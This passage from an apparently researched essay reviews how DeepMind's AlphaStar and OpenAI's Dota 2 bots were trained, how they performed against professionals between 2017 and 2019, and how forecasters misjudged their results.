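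AlphaStar often played professionals in its final games, beating some and losing to others (Irpan, 2019, *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*). Irpan's impression was that players generally agreed AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but could often win anyway because it carried out its plans so well.

The professional Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha described one such gap, a game AlphaStar lost to an unusual army made up entirely of air units. Exploiters are meant to prepare it for surprises like this. Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, the top British player, was disappointed by its strategic decisions.

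*AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), a forum post by someone who had followed the ladder games, describes a stranger mistake. Playing Terran, AlphaStar built factories so close together that its new units could not get out. Terran players can lift most of their production buildings off the ground and move them, but AlphaStar destroyed one of the buildings and started rebuilding it in the same place before the units had left.

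A commenter on Korzekwa's article complained that the ladder agents did little scouting and did not switch to a different kind of army during a game. AlphaStar did look for approaching armies and respond to them, but players found that it did little scouting of the opponent's buildings, which reveals an attack before the units for it exist. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that he had seen AlphaStar blow up its own units with attacks that hit everything in an area.

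The forum post attributes the lack of strategy to the training method. A person can reason that an attack will fail against a certain response and prepare something else. An agent in the league mostly learned this by losing to an opponent that responded that way. Agents didn't learn to deal with responses that none of them tried, and covering every strategy that people might use would take an enormous number of agents and games.

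The post's main example is Zerg, which requires constant scouting and adjusting to play well. AlphaStar struggled to do this, so its Zerg agents settled on early attacks that a prepared opponent could easily stop. According to the post, this also weakened its Protoss and Terran agents, because they had never practiced against a Zerg player who prepares for a long game.

The results support only part of this explanation. Zerg was AlphaStar's weakest race, as one would expect from the post. But against human Zerg players, its Protoss won 10 of 12 games and its Terran won 10 of 15. Protoss's rating in these games was slightly above its overall rating, and Terran's was slightly below. These samples are too small to rule out a weakness against Zerg, but they show no sign of a large one. The post's broader claim that AlphaStar could not reason about cause and effect is also hard to establish from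 recordings, since an agent with too little training might make the same mistakes.

DeepMind told reporters that it had completed the StarCraft II challenge. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, called AlphaStar essentially superhuman and said he had not expected this for perhaps another couple of years. Churchill was not convinced, and his description fits the ratings better than Dodge's. He called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program so far, but thought it was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen and "not yet even close" to a world champion's level. In Smithsonian magazine, he compared the professionals it had beaten to benchwarmers in the NBA.

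### BlizzCon 2019

Two days after the paper came out, Blizzard let visitors play against AlphaStar at BlizzCon, its convention in Anaheim, on November 1 and 2. Digital Trends (2019) called AlphaStar nearly impossible to beat and described the same camera restriction and limit of 22 actions. Most visitors would have had little chance against any Grandmaster, so their losses add almost no evidence beyond the ladder results.

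StarCraft fans also cite informal games that Serral played against AlphaStar at the event. These would matter more, because the ladder test left open whether AlphaStar could beat a champion, but they are too weak a basis for deciding. A reliable account of the score and conditions is hard to find. Professionals depend on their own keyboard, mouse and hotkey settings, and a few casual games at a convention are a poor substitute for a series that both sides have agreed to and prepared for.

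### Irpan's forecasts

Irpan made two sets of forecasts about AlphaStar in 2019 and reviewed them after the ladder results came out. In February, shortly after the broadcast, he expected that if DeepMind removed the whole-map view but added no other restrictions, AlphaStar would be able to beat any professional in a best-of-five series within a year, in any match-up and on any set of maps. If DeepMind also tightened the speed limits, he thought this was less likely, but still more than 50 percent likely.

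Irpan was optimistic because AlphaStar had improved very quickly, and because he thought the team loved the game and would keep going until nobody could doubt that machine learning could beat professionals under reasonable conditions. He also predicted that DeepMind would respond to the criticism, and suggested tighter speed limits, which he thought should force AlphaStar to learn new strategies if it had been relying too heavily on its Stalker control.

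He was right about that. DeepMind tightened the limits, and TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar's strategies soon became more varied. Before that, it had often favored a single type of unit and won with one perfectly executed attack.

But the tighter limits also meant that Irpan's more confident forecast no longer applied, since it assumed no limits. The other forecast was still very demanding. "Any pro" includes the world champion, and "any matchup" presumably means that AlphaStar has to win even with its weakest race. On the ladder, that race was Zerg, which was rated nearly 1,300 points below Serral's 2024 rating.

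When Blizzard announced the ladder test in July, Irpan became more confident. He wrote that he expected AlphaStar "to beat everyone in blind games by this point". AlphaStar then lost 29 of its last 90 games, and Irpan called the prediction "rather decidedly wrong" in his review.

Irpan explained that he had read too much into the announcement. DeepMind usually publicizes its work only when it is very confident of the result, so he assumed that AlphaStar could already beat everyone. This reasoning would have worked in January, when DeepMind had already won ten games in private before it announced a broadcast. But DeepMind needed players' consent for the ladder test, and Irpan suspected that it disclosed the test partly for legal reasons. DeepMind had to announce the test before it knew how well AlphaStar would do, so the announcement showed only that it thought the test was worth running.

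By November, Irpan had lowered his probability for the February forecast from about 55 percent to 45 percent. The new estimate assumed DeepMind was still working on AlphaStar, and he admitted he had lost track of whether it was. Even with that assumption, 45 percent seems too high, because AlphaStar would have had to go from losing a third of its ladder games to beating every professional with every race in about three months.

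Irpan had expected DeepMind to continue until AlphaStar was better than everyone, though there was good reason to doubt this. Scientific American had already reported that DeepMind considered the challenge complete, and David Silver, one of the project's leaders, had said that the lab "may rest at this point". Irpan did not separately estimate the probability that DeepMind would decide Grandmaster level was good enough.

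## OpenAI's Dota 2 bots and The International 2018

OpenAI developed its Dota 2 bots much more publicly than DeepMind developed AlphaStar. It demonstrated a one-on-one bot on stage in August 2017, announced in June 2018 that it hoped to beat top professionals that summer, and held a public test match on August 5. Forecasters therefore had recent results to work from, but Metaculus users still gave OpenAI Five an 89 percent chance of winning most of its matches at The International 2018. OpenAI Five played two matches there and lost both.

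### The bot that beat Dendi

At The International in August 2017, OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot played one-on-one against Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion. The first game lasted less than ten minutes. Dendi resigned the second and declined to play a third, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk-backed startup comprehensively defeats world's best Dota 2 gamers*.

The bot had improved quickly. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) recounts that in early June it beat a tester who was better than about 15 percent of players. On July 8 it barely won its first game against a semi-professional. By August 10 it had beaten Arteezy 10–0 and SumaiL 6–0. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) describes Arteezy as the top overall player in the world and SumaiL as the top one-on-one player.

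The one-on-one format leaves out most of what makes Dota 2 difficult. There are no teammates to coordinate with and no draft in which ten heroes have to fit together. The players mostly fight over one of the three lanes, the paths that creeps follow between the bases, so they rarely have to decide where on the map to be. A player can win by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower, long before the late game. Engadget's *‘Dota 2’ veterans steamrolled by AI team in exhibition match* points out that the bot had also mastered only one of more than 100 heroes, and Vice notes that the match had no runes, the power-ups that normally appear on the map.

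OpenAI replied that these were standard tournament rules for one-on-one play and that it had not simplified anything for the bot. That defense is fair, but the result is still not good evidence about the five-player game. Speed also mattered more in one-on-one play. The bot reacted in 67 milliseconds on average, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the bot's advantages over people were greatest in this format.

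### How visitors beat it

SumaiL called the bot unbeatable. OpenAI then let visitors to The International try to beat it using any method they could think of. In more than 1,000 games, the visitors found three methods that worked.

The first way to beat the bot was to lure its creeps away as soon as they appeared. A player who did this repeatedly ended up with dozens of creeps chasing them around the map, and the bot's undefended tower eventually fell. The second was to buy two cheap items that made the player's hero faster than the bot's. This was enough for an early kill, after which the player needed only one more kill to win. The third was to hit the bot with three to five damaging spells in quick succession at the start. This took a lot of skill, but several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it, although most of the professionals who had lost to the bot were rated above 8,000.

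Irpan (2019) notes that the visitors faced an older version, so the bot they beat was not necessarily the one that had beaten SumaiL. But one professional, Pajkatt, had found a similar weakness on the Monday of the tournament, when he won a game by buying a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never trained against an opponent who bought the wand early. OpenAI added the item to training, and thought it could deal with the visitors' tricks in the same way.

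It did not expect this approach to work for five-player games, where strange situations are common and a bot would have to handle ones it had never seen.

### How OpenAI trained five heroes

After the Dendi match, OpenAI expected to begin with imitation and had collected 5.8 million recorded games by expert players to train on. OpenAI Five instead learned to play entirely by self-play. Berner and colleagues used human games only to find which items people usually buy for each hero, so that they could vary the items in training.

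Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. Each copy received nearly identical information, plus a signal identifying its hero. They could not send one another messages. Irpan (2018) had expected teamwork to require some communication, but realized that the copies hardly needed it. Each copy received the position, health and available spells of every teammate, so it could usually work out what the others had just done.

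The network received about 20,000 numbers describing the game, instead of an image of the screen. OpenAI trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method. Roughly, the method makes an action more likely if the reward that followed it was higher than the network had predicted. It also limits how much a single update can change the network's behavior.

Most of the reward came during the game, for things players generally agree are good. In the final version, each hero received 5 points for a win, lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 points for each unit of gold. Killing an enemy hero carried a small penalty to keep the total reward for a kill from becoming too large. The hero still came out ahead, because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience.

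Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so most of these rewards would come near the end, and the network would learn little about the opening. To prevent this, OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. A gain of 500 gold was worth 3 points at the start and about 0.65 points after half an hour. OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, which prevented both teams from gaining at once.

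The designers also had to decide whether a hero should care about its own reward or the team's. They controlled this with a number called team spirit, written τ:

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Here ρ is the hero's own reward, ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, and r is the reward used in training. If one hero earns 10 points and the others earn nothing, the average is 2. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 7.6 points and each of the others receives 0.6. With τ = 1, all five receive 2.

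OpenAI wanted to reach τ = 1 eventually, because heroes win or lose as a team. But sharing every reward from the start makes it hard for a hero to learn which of its own actions were useful. OpenAI therefore started with a low τ, so that each hero could learn basic skills, and raised it later.

A fifth of the training games were against older versions, and OpenAI did not choose these at random. Each old version i had a score qᵢ, and the system chose it with a probability proportional to e^qᵢ. When the current version beat it, its score fell:

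qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N pᵢ)

N is the number of old versions and pᵢ is the probability of choosing version i. If the current version lost, the old version's score stayed the same. With 100 equally likely opponents, one loss lowers an old version's score by 0.01 and makes it about 1 percent less likely to be chosen again. Versions that could still win therefore remained common. AlphaStar's main agents also concentrated on difficult opponents, but OpenAI Five had only its own past versions to practice against and no exploiter agents to search for its weaknesses.

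OpenAI randomly varied parts of the game during training. In March 2017, its first one-on-one agent beat other bots but became confused against people. It began to beat people after OpenAI randomized the heroes' health, speed and starting level in training. OpenAI used the same technique for OpenAI Five, and also varied the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that guards valuable items. At full strength, Roshan killed the untrained heroes so reliably that they learned to stay away for good. Sometimes giving Roshan almost no health let them discover that it was worth attacking.

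In June 2018, OpenAI Five played 180 years of games against itself every day, nearly as much as an AlphaStar agent played in its whole training. It used 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores. OpenAI had not expected self-play with a standard algorithm to be enough, because many researchers thought such long games would require a fundamentally new method.

The bots used hand-written rules, rather than the network, to buy items, choose which abilities to improve and direct the courier, the unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

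### The benchmark match

The June version of OpenAI Five played a much reduced form of Dota 2. Both teams had to use the same five heroes, and the rules excluded Roshan, invisibility and wards (items that reveal part of the map). Under these rules, OpenAI Five won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team.

By July, OpenAI had added all three features and increased the hero pool to 18. According to OpenAI, many commenters had thought this would take another year. OpenAI scheduled a match for August 5 in San Francisco to find out whether its bots had any chance of reaching the level of top professionals by the end of the month. The opponents were Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander, most of them former professionals who had become commentators.

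The rules still excluded illusions (copies of a hero that confuse opponents), summoned units and some items. The biggest change from normal play was that each hero had its own courier, which the enemy could not kill. Normally, a team shared one courier, and losing it was a setback.

OpenAI also slowed the bots' reactions from 80 to 200 milliseconds, much closer to a person's. gwern quotes the AI researcher Mike Cook, who pointed out that the bots still read the entire visible game within those 200 milliseconds, including things off screen that a person must click to see. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) adds that people often need a second or two to decide on an important spell. OpenAI saw no sign that the slower reactions had changed how the bots played, and believed the bots' main strength was teamwork.

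The bots won the first game in under 22 minutes and the second in under 25. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reports that the bots led by 13 kills to 4 after ten minutes of the first game. Merlini had not expected them to attack so early or so aggressively. The human players found some weaknesses. The bots placed wards in awkward positions and let opponents escape by turning invisible. When a wall of rock blocked one bot's path, it stood there until it died.

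In both of these games, the bots also drafted their own heroes. The network could estimate its chance of winning from the start of a game, so OpenAI had it evaluate all 11 million possible match-ups of two teams from the 18 heroes. A search program then picked each hero, assuming the opponents would make the best possible reply. After the first draft, the network estimated that the bots had a 95 percent chance of winning, although human observers thought the teams were about even. After the second, it estimated a 76 percent chance.

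For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose the bots' heroes. The audience deliberately picked what GosuGamers calls a "greedy, all-core draft", a team of heroes who all need a lot of gold and have nobody to support them. The bots estimated their chance of winning at 2.9 percent before the game. The estimate rose to 17 percent at one point, but they lost after nearly 36 minutes.

### Team Secret and the losses in Vancouver

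Four days after the benchmark, OpenAI Five played a private best-of-three against Team Secret, one of the strongest professional teams in the world. It won the first game in 17 minutes and lost the next two. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman disclosed this on August 21, the day before the first match at The International. He wrote that Team Secret had "crushed" the bots after adjusting to their style, and that the bots had also lost to several non-professional teams the previous week.

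After viewers complained that the benchmark did not look like real Dota, OpenAI replaced the five invulnerable couriers with a single one that the enemy could kill. The bots had less than a week to train with the new rule. The old rule had shaped their whole style, because constant deliveries of healing items let them keep attacking when heroes would normally have to retreat. According to its log of changes, OpenAI also removed some "cheating" observations at the same time. Berner and colleagues do not explain what these were, but the benchmark version may have received information that players could not see.

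The first match, on August 22, was against paiN Gaming, a mostly Brazilian team that OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes as one of the top 18 in the world. To save time, the teams did not draft, and a third party provided their heroes. Some of the bots began by walking in circles, but they recovered and won many fights. But they also hesitated outside Roshan's lair and wasted powerful spells when few or no enemies were nearby. PaiN gradually destroyed their towers and won after more than 50 minutes.

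OpenAI's engineers changed the reward system overnight, reducing the rewards for kills and gold and hoping the bots would concentrate on winning, according to The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018). They had also been adjusting the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network, to find a last-minute improvement. Berner and colleagues later listed this among the project's "bloopers" and concluded that people under time pressure are bad at choosing such settings.

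On August 23, the bots played a team of Chinese stars who had earned an average of about $1 million each in tournaments. The bots led nine kills to four early on, and the game was still about even after 23 minutes. The Chinese players then pulled ahead in gold, bought stronger items and won after about 45 minutes. OpenAI had planned a best-of-three against human teams, so the second loss ended the event.

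OpenAI wrote that the bots had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Accounts of the matches support this for roughly the first 20 minutes. The claim is harder to assess after that, because Brockman said the network's estimates of its chances were unreliable for these games. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) notes that the bots usually kept up in kills but rarely in gold, which is often a better measure of who is winning.

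The table lists OpenAI Five's major games that August, as recorded by Berner and colleagues.

| Date | Opponent | Result | Length (minutes) | Bots' heroes | Couriers per team |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| August 5 | Benchmark team | Won | 22 | Own draft | Five |
| August 5 | Benchmark team | Won | 25 | Own draft | Five |
| August 5 | Benchmark team | Lost | 36 | Audience's choice | Five |
| August 9 | Team Secret | Won | 17 | Own draft | Five |
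| August 9 | Team Secret | Lost | 49 | Own draft | Five |
| August 9 | Team Secret | Lost | 39 | Own draft | Five |
| August 22 | paiN Gaming | Lost | 52 | Third party's choice | One |
| August 23 | Chinese stars | Lost | 46 | Third party's choice | One |

OpenAI did not believe that the courier change caused the losses. The bots' earlier series against Team Secret supports this, since they lost to that professional team under the old rule of five couriers and with heroes they had chosen themselves. The new rule may still have hurt their play in August, because they had trained with it for only a few days. In October, after more training, they beat the professional team Lithium twice with the same heroes as at The International.

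### What people predicted

OpenAI gave no probability for its August goal. In June it warned that it might fail but thought it had "a real shot" with hard work and some luck. It was less hopeful by August, when Brockman said before the first match that an internal poll of employees had put the chance of winning below 50 percent. Berner and colleagues recall that the team thought the bots were probably not yet as good as the very best players.

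On June 27, Irpan gave OpenAI about a 50 percent chance. He saw no sign that the bots had stopped improving, so his main uncertainty was whether two months would be enough. He expected the engineering to take longer than the learning. OpenAI still had to add wards and Roshan, and he assumed it would then have to retrain the bots from scratch and would hit at least one serious bug.

Irpan noted that the schedule would look much better if OpenAI could build on its existing bots. OpenAI did so with a method it called surgery, which transferred a trained network's parameters to a changed network or a changed game without losing the network's skills. A forecaster who shared Irpan's view in June would have had good reason to become more optimistic in July, when OpenAI announced that wards and Roshan were working.

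Irpan also predicted that the match would be one-sided, whoever won, because only a narrow range of skill produces an even game. The prediction fit the benchmark well, but both matches at The International were close for a long time.

The players who lost the benchmark disagreed about what would happen next. Fogged told PC Gamer that the bots would win. MoonMeander thought the professionals might lose a few games at first, but would bring their chances closer to even by learning how to draft and play against the bots.

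Metaculus users were nearly as confident as Fogged. On the question *Will OpenAI Five win the majority of its DotA 2 matches*, the community forecast from 48 people was 89 percent, with the middle half of the forecasts between 75 and 95 percent. The bots won none of their matches, so the question resolved as No, which gives the forecast a Brier score of about 0.79. The outcome was clearer than for most of the StarCraft forecasts because the question specified the event and the share of matches the bots had to win.

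Machine learning researchers also made forecasts that summer. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people who had attended ICML and IJCAI, two AI conferences held in Stockholm in July 2018. It was mainly about the automation of human work, but it included four short-term questions to test how well respondents could forecast. One asked for the probability that OpenAI would beat a professional team at Dota 2.

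The paper does not report the answers, only that 41 of the 157 experts in the whole survey gave a probability of 0 or 100 percent to at least one of the short-term questions. That total includes people from a third conference, who answered a question about faked videos instead of the one about Dota 2. The paper therefore does not show whether researchers were more cautious than Metaculus users.

This is a pity, because 119 people from the two Stockholm conferences completed the survey, more than twice as many as answered the Metaculus question. Most probably answered before the benchmark, but they responded by email and received reminders, so some may have replied later. Their forecasts might also have been hard to score, because the bots beat Team Secret in one game on August 9 but lost the series, and it is unclear from the paper's summary of the question whether a single game or the series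 would count.

### Why the benchmark misled forecasters

It is unclear how many of the Metaculus forecasts were made after August 5, so the benchmark may not explain all of the forecasters' confidence. But it was the most recent and prominent public evidence, and PC Gamer reports that it led some people to predict a win at The International.

The draft probably mattered more than it seemed to. The bots' 95 percent estimate for the first game came from games against themselves, so if it was accurate, a copy of OpenAI Five playing the human team's heroes would have lost about 19 times out of 20. The first game therefore showed little about whether the bots could outplay the human team after the draft. The second showed somewhat more, though the draft still gave the bots about a three-in-four chance against an equal opponent. In the third, the draft favored the humans, because the audience had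 given the bots a hopeless team. None of the three games showed how the bots would do with balanced heroes, which they had at The International.

It was also easy to overestimate the opponents. The benchmark players were at the 99.95th percentile, so among a million players, 500 would be better. They also did not compete as a regular team. OpenAI itself wrote that the players at The International were significantly better.

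The games also ended too soon to test the bots' long-range planning. In August, the bots lost every major game that lasted more than 25 minutes. This is partly because people surrendered in all three games the bots won, which made those games shorter. But it also fits Berner and colleagues' description of the bots' early style. They fought in large groups from the start and could win quickly if this worked, but had no good way to recover if it didn't. The extra couriers made this style more effective. The benchmark team never survived the early attacks with a reasonable set of heroes, so viewers did not see what would happen if a strong team did.

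Team Secret survived the bots in its second game, but this was not public for another 12 days. Anyone following only the broadcasts would have seen the bots win two games easily and lose a third that was played mostly for fun. Including the Team Secret games, the bots had won three of six, and had lost two of three against the only top professional team they had played. Brockman disclosed the Team Secret results just one day before the first match, which left little time to revise a forecast.

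Finally, the one-on-one bot's rapid progress was a misleading precedent. It had gone from barely beating a semi-professional to beating the best players in the world in about a month. OpenAI Five was on a similar schedule in 2018, and between June and August OpenAI more than tripled the computing used to train it, from 11 to 35 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a full day.) The bots kept improving, as it was reasonable to expect, but by the time they beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019, OpenAI had used about 770 petaflop/s-days, some 22 times the August figure.

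## OpenAI Five beats the world champions and then meets the public

OpenAI Five played OG, the winners of The International 2018, in San Francisco on April 13, 2019, and won both games. Five days later, OpenAI let anyone play against the bots, which won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games over a long weekend. Both events used only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. Even with this restriction, one team in the public games beat the bots ten times in a row.

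### Eight months of extra training

After the defeats in Vancouver, OpenAI wrote that the bots needed bug fixes, more training and less scripted logic. It later credited the win over OG mainly to the training. According to OpenAI (2019), the bots that met OG had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against themselves, up from about 10,000 before Vancouver, and had used eight times as much computing. OpenAI's earlier figure for August implies a 22-fold increase in computing, perhaps because it describes a version from earlier that month.

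The computing grew faster than the playing time partly because the network also grew. On August 26, three days after the second defeat, OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory layer, which carries information from one moment to the next. This raised the number of adjustable parameters from 44 million to 157 million, according to Berner and colleagues.

OpenAI also moved the bots to new versions of Dota 2 in December and again in April, eight days before the match. In December it gave the network control of buyback (paying gold to revive a dead hero immediately), which a script had previously handled.

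Scripts still made some decisions, including which items a hero kept ready for use. In a question-and-answer session with players, archived by gwern, OpenAI's researchers said they had trained the network to make that choice itself, but it did no better than the script. They removed the feature shortly before the match because training had become unstable and they suspected that recent additions were the cause.

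The final bots won 99.9 percent of their games against the Vancouver version. This figure somewhat overstates their advantage, because the games used the latest version of Dota 2, on which the older bots had never trained. Results against people are better evidence. Between October and February, OpenAI Five won ten private games against professional teams: three against Lithium, four against SG Esports and three against Alliance.

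Those games also help answer a question that gwern raised after the OG match. In August the bots had lost every major game that lasted more than 25 minutes, and gwern wondered whether they had since learned to recover from a bad start or had only become so strong early on that nobody could test whether they could recover. Of the twelve games against Lithium, SG Esports, Alliance and OG, nine lasted more than 25 minutes, including two of over 48 minutes, and the bots won all nine. This shows that they could win long games, but it doesn't prove that they could come from behind, because the list of results doesn't show who was ahead at each point. Berner and colleagues also report that the later bots gave more of the gold to their strongest heroes and avoided fights when they were losing.

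Before the match, Irpan thought OG could win only if the rules changed radically. He noted that OG, although the reigning champions, were only about 11th in the GosuGamers ranking. He didn't think this mattered, because a program that can beat strong professionals should need only more training to beat the best. AlphaStar gives reason to doubt that, since it stopped short of the top players. The OG match shows that the bots could beat a very good professional team, and OG's world title adds less to that result than it seems to.

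### The two games

OpenAI Five drafted its heroes the same way it had in August. Before the draft, it estimated its chance of winning the first game at 52.8 percent. OG's first choice raised the estimate to 65.1 percent, and gwern's notes give a final figure of about 70 percent.

Some of OG's choices were deliberately odd. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that the team was trying to exploit the bots' supposed weakness against early ambushes and unpredictable play. Topson unconventionally played the hero Riki in the middle lane, and his teammate Sébastien Debs used Viper to "cut" creeps, killing them before they could reach the fighting.

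The plan worked for a while. The bots killed an OG hero within ten seconds, but after about five minutes OG quickly killed three of theirs. After 18 minutes OG led by 19 kills to 16, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019). Around then the bots killed three OG heroes in a row and gathered in the middle lane, and the network's estimate of its chance of winning rose to 95 percent. OpenAI's researchers recalled that the game still looked even to most of them. The bots soon won another fight and pushed into OG's base, though OG held out until the 39th minute. OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, told the audience he had thought his team had the first game "for sure".

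The second game was much more one-sided, even though OG had a better draft. The bots estimated their chance of winning at about 60 percent beforehand. By 17 minutes they were destroying the barracks, which are important buildings inside OG's base, and they won in under 21 minutes.

These drafts gave the bots a smaller advantage than the ones in the August benchmark, where the bots had estimated a 95 percent chance of winning before the first game. If their estimates of 70 and 60 percent for these two games were accurate, a team with the bots' heroes would have beaten an equally skilled opponent 2–0 about 42 percent of the time.

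Accounts differ on how the bots won. Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* attributed the result chiefly to early gambles that paid off, and suggested OG might have done better if the bots had not taken the lead so soon. This fits the second game, but OG was ahead in kills almost halfway through the first. Dotabuff (2019) gave more weight to split-second decisions in fights, such as which enemy to attack and how long a hero could survive. It also noted that the bots used buyback early, which kept all five heroes available to fight and preserved their lead in experience. Irpan thought early buybacks might be a good idea that people had overlooked, or just odd behavior from a program that was winning anyway.

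### The remaining restrictions

OpenAI's Filip Wolski told The Register that the rules for the match were almost the same as in Vancouver, so the bots did not improve by playing an easier game. The pool had one hero fewer than in August because OpenAI had dropped Lich after an update changed his abilities. The table compares the match conditions with ordinary play, using figures from Berner and colleagues.

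| Condition | OpenAI Five against OG | People in an ordinary match |
|---|---|---|
| Heroes | 17, for both teams | 117 |
| Items and power-ups | No Illusion Rune, Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style or Necronomicon, for either team | All available |
| Information | About 16,000 values, 7.5 times a second | A screen, with a camera and menus |
| Reaction time | 167 to 267 milliseconds, 217 on average | About 250 milliseconds in simple laboratory tests |
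| Scripted decisions | Buying items, ability upgrades, courier, items kept in reserve | None |

OpenAI excluded four items and power-ups, all of which let a player control several units at once, to avoid the extra engineering. It left out heroes that depend on illusions or summoned creatures for the same reason.

The Register also wrote that OpenAI Five could see the whole map, which is misleading. The fog of war hid enemies from the bots as it does from human players, and when an enemy hero disappeared, the network kept receiving the information from when the hero was last visible. But the bots received everything visible to their team all at once, without having to move a camera or click.

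Berner and colleagues do not think this seriously biased the comparison with people. They point out that a person could obtain all the information the bots received, and that the bots lacked a few details available to people. Still, they report no experiment in which the bots had to look around the map, and the advantage would have mattered most in fights, where the bots were strongest. One player in the session that gwern archived complained that calculating the exact damage of several spells was "out-mathing" a person rather than outplaying one. Irpan, who was less troubled, thought the bots looked like a player with extremely good control, doing things that were very difficult but not impossible for a person.

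The reaction time comes from how OpenAI connected the bots to the game. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and the network received information every fourth frame. While it calculated a response, the game ran for another four frames. The bots therefore reacted to an unexpected event five to eight frames later, depending on when it happened. The average delay was 6.5 frames, or 217 milliseconds.

That is only slightly faster than the 250 milliseconds people take in laboratory tests, but those tests measure a simple response to a signal. Dota 2 players also have to work out what has happened and choose what to do, so Berner and colleagues think the laboratory figure is probably too low for the game. The bots' reaction time never exceeded 267 milliseconds, however crowded the fight, whereas people slow down when they are distracted or surprised.

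### How much the hero pool leaves out

The number of ways to choose a team of five from n heroes is

C(n, 5) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) / 120

The calculation divides by 120 because the order of the five heroes doesn't matter. With 17 heroes, the first team has 6,188 possible line-ups. The second team chooses from the remaining 12 heroes, so it has 792. Multiplying the two gives 4,900,896 match-ups, and OpenAI evaluated all of them before the draft.

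With 117 heroes, the first team has 167,549,733 possible line-ups and the second has 134,153,712. That makes about 22 quadrillion match-ups, 4.6 billion times as many as with 17 heroes. At one millisecond per match-up, a computer would need 82 minutes to evaluate them all with 17 heroes and about 700,000 years with 117. OpenAI's drafting method therefore depended on the small pool, and Irpan expected that a full pool would require a program that learned how to draft.

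Experience would also be spread much more thinly with the full roster. If an average training game lasted 45 minutes, 45,000 years of play would be about 500 million games, enough to play each match-up in the small pool about 100 times but to cover only about one in 43 million match-ups with the full roster.

These figures overstate the problem's difficulty, because a player doesn't need to have seen every match-up. Professionals regularly play combinations of heroes they have never tried, because they understand what each hero does and can work out how a new team should play. A neural network may be able to do something similar, so researchers have to measure by experiment how much harder the problem gets with more heroes.

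Berner and colleagues trained small versions of the program with hero pools of different sizes. Early training with 80 heroes was about 80 percent as fast as with 17. They conclude that a full training run with the larger pool might reach a similar level with about 20 percent more time, though the increase would be 25 percent if the speed stayed at 80 percent.

However, the experiment covered only the early stages of training, when the bots were still far from professional level. The test games also used just five heroes, so that runs with different pools could be compared fairly. They measured how much the extra heroes slowed the bots' learning of those five, and did not show how well the bots played the other 75. Jonathan Raiman, one of the researchers, told players that the team had seen rapid improvement with unfamiliar heroes but called this evidence anecdotal.

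OpenAI's attempt to add heroes to the main program went less well. After Vancouver it first added Drow Ranger and Huskar, which the bots learned to play nearly as well as the original heroes. It then added Pugna, Pudge, Venomancer, Mirana and Windranger, bringing the pool to 25. After several weeks of training, the bots played the new heroes at a rating of about 5,000, or around the 95th percentile of players, which is good for an amateur but far below professional level. The bots were still improving, but too slowly to be ready for the match against OG, so OpenAI went back to the smaller pool.

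OpenAI had not found out why progress was slow. It suggested that the network might be too small, that the new heroes might need different training opponents, or that the bots might need more time with them, having practiced the other heroes for months. After the match, it chose not to continue. The researcher David Farhi said the team saw little more to gain from competition once it had beaten OG with 17 heroes, and wanted to use Dota 2 to study reinforcement learning instead. The paper's prediction about larger hero pools therefore remained untested for Dota 2, although later programs for other MOBAs used more heroes.

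### Was it Dota 2?

Many players disputed that OpenAI had conquered their game. One compared the result to declaring victory in chess after a program had mastered a single line of one opening. OpenAI could fairly reply that the restrictions applied to both sides. OG could choose from the same heroes as the bots, and neither team could use the four banned items.

Identical rules can still suit one side better, so the reply answers only the charge that the rules openly favored the bots. The bots had trained only on the restricted game, while OG's players had spent years on the full one and had little reason to study a version that no tournament used. A commenter on gwern's discussion of the match pointed out that professional teams would probably not bother to study it unless someone offered a large prize.

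OpenAI also chose the heroes partly to suit the bots. It began with heroes that it expected the bots to learn easily, mostly ones with simple abilities that attack from a distance, and added others later for balance. Another commenter argued that this removed the usual counter to the bots' style. The bots tended to gather and attack together. People normally counter this by "split pushing", in which fast-moving heroes slip past the enemy and destroy buildings elsewhere on the map, but the heroes best suited to it were not in the pool.

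gwern thought the critics were too sure that the method could not handle the whole game. After the one-on-one bot appeared in 2017, it would have been just as easy to say that the same kind of training would never work for teams of five. This is a good reason not to predict that the full game was out of reach. But it concerns what OpenAI could have done with more time, and it does not turn a match with 17 heroes into a match with 117.

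The objection seems to limit what the result shows, but not to justify dismissing it. Teams still had to draft, manage their gold, coordinate five heroes and fight without seeing the whole map, and OG were world-class at all of these. The bots beat a champion team at a large part of Dota 2, but nobody found out whether they could have won at the full game.

### Four days against the public

In 2017, visitors to The International found ways to beat OpenAI's one-on-one bot, and OpenAI wanted the public to try the same with OpenAI Five. From the evening of April 18 to the end of April 21, anyone could play against the bots through a website called OpenAI Five Arena. OpenAI presented it as a test of whether people could reliably beat them.

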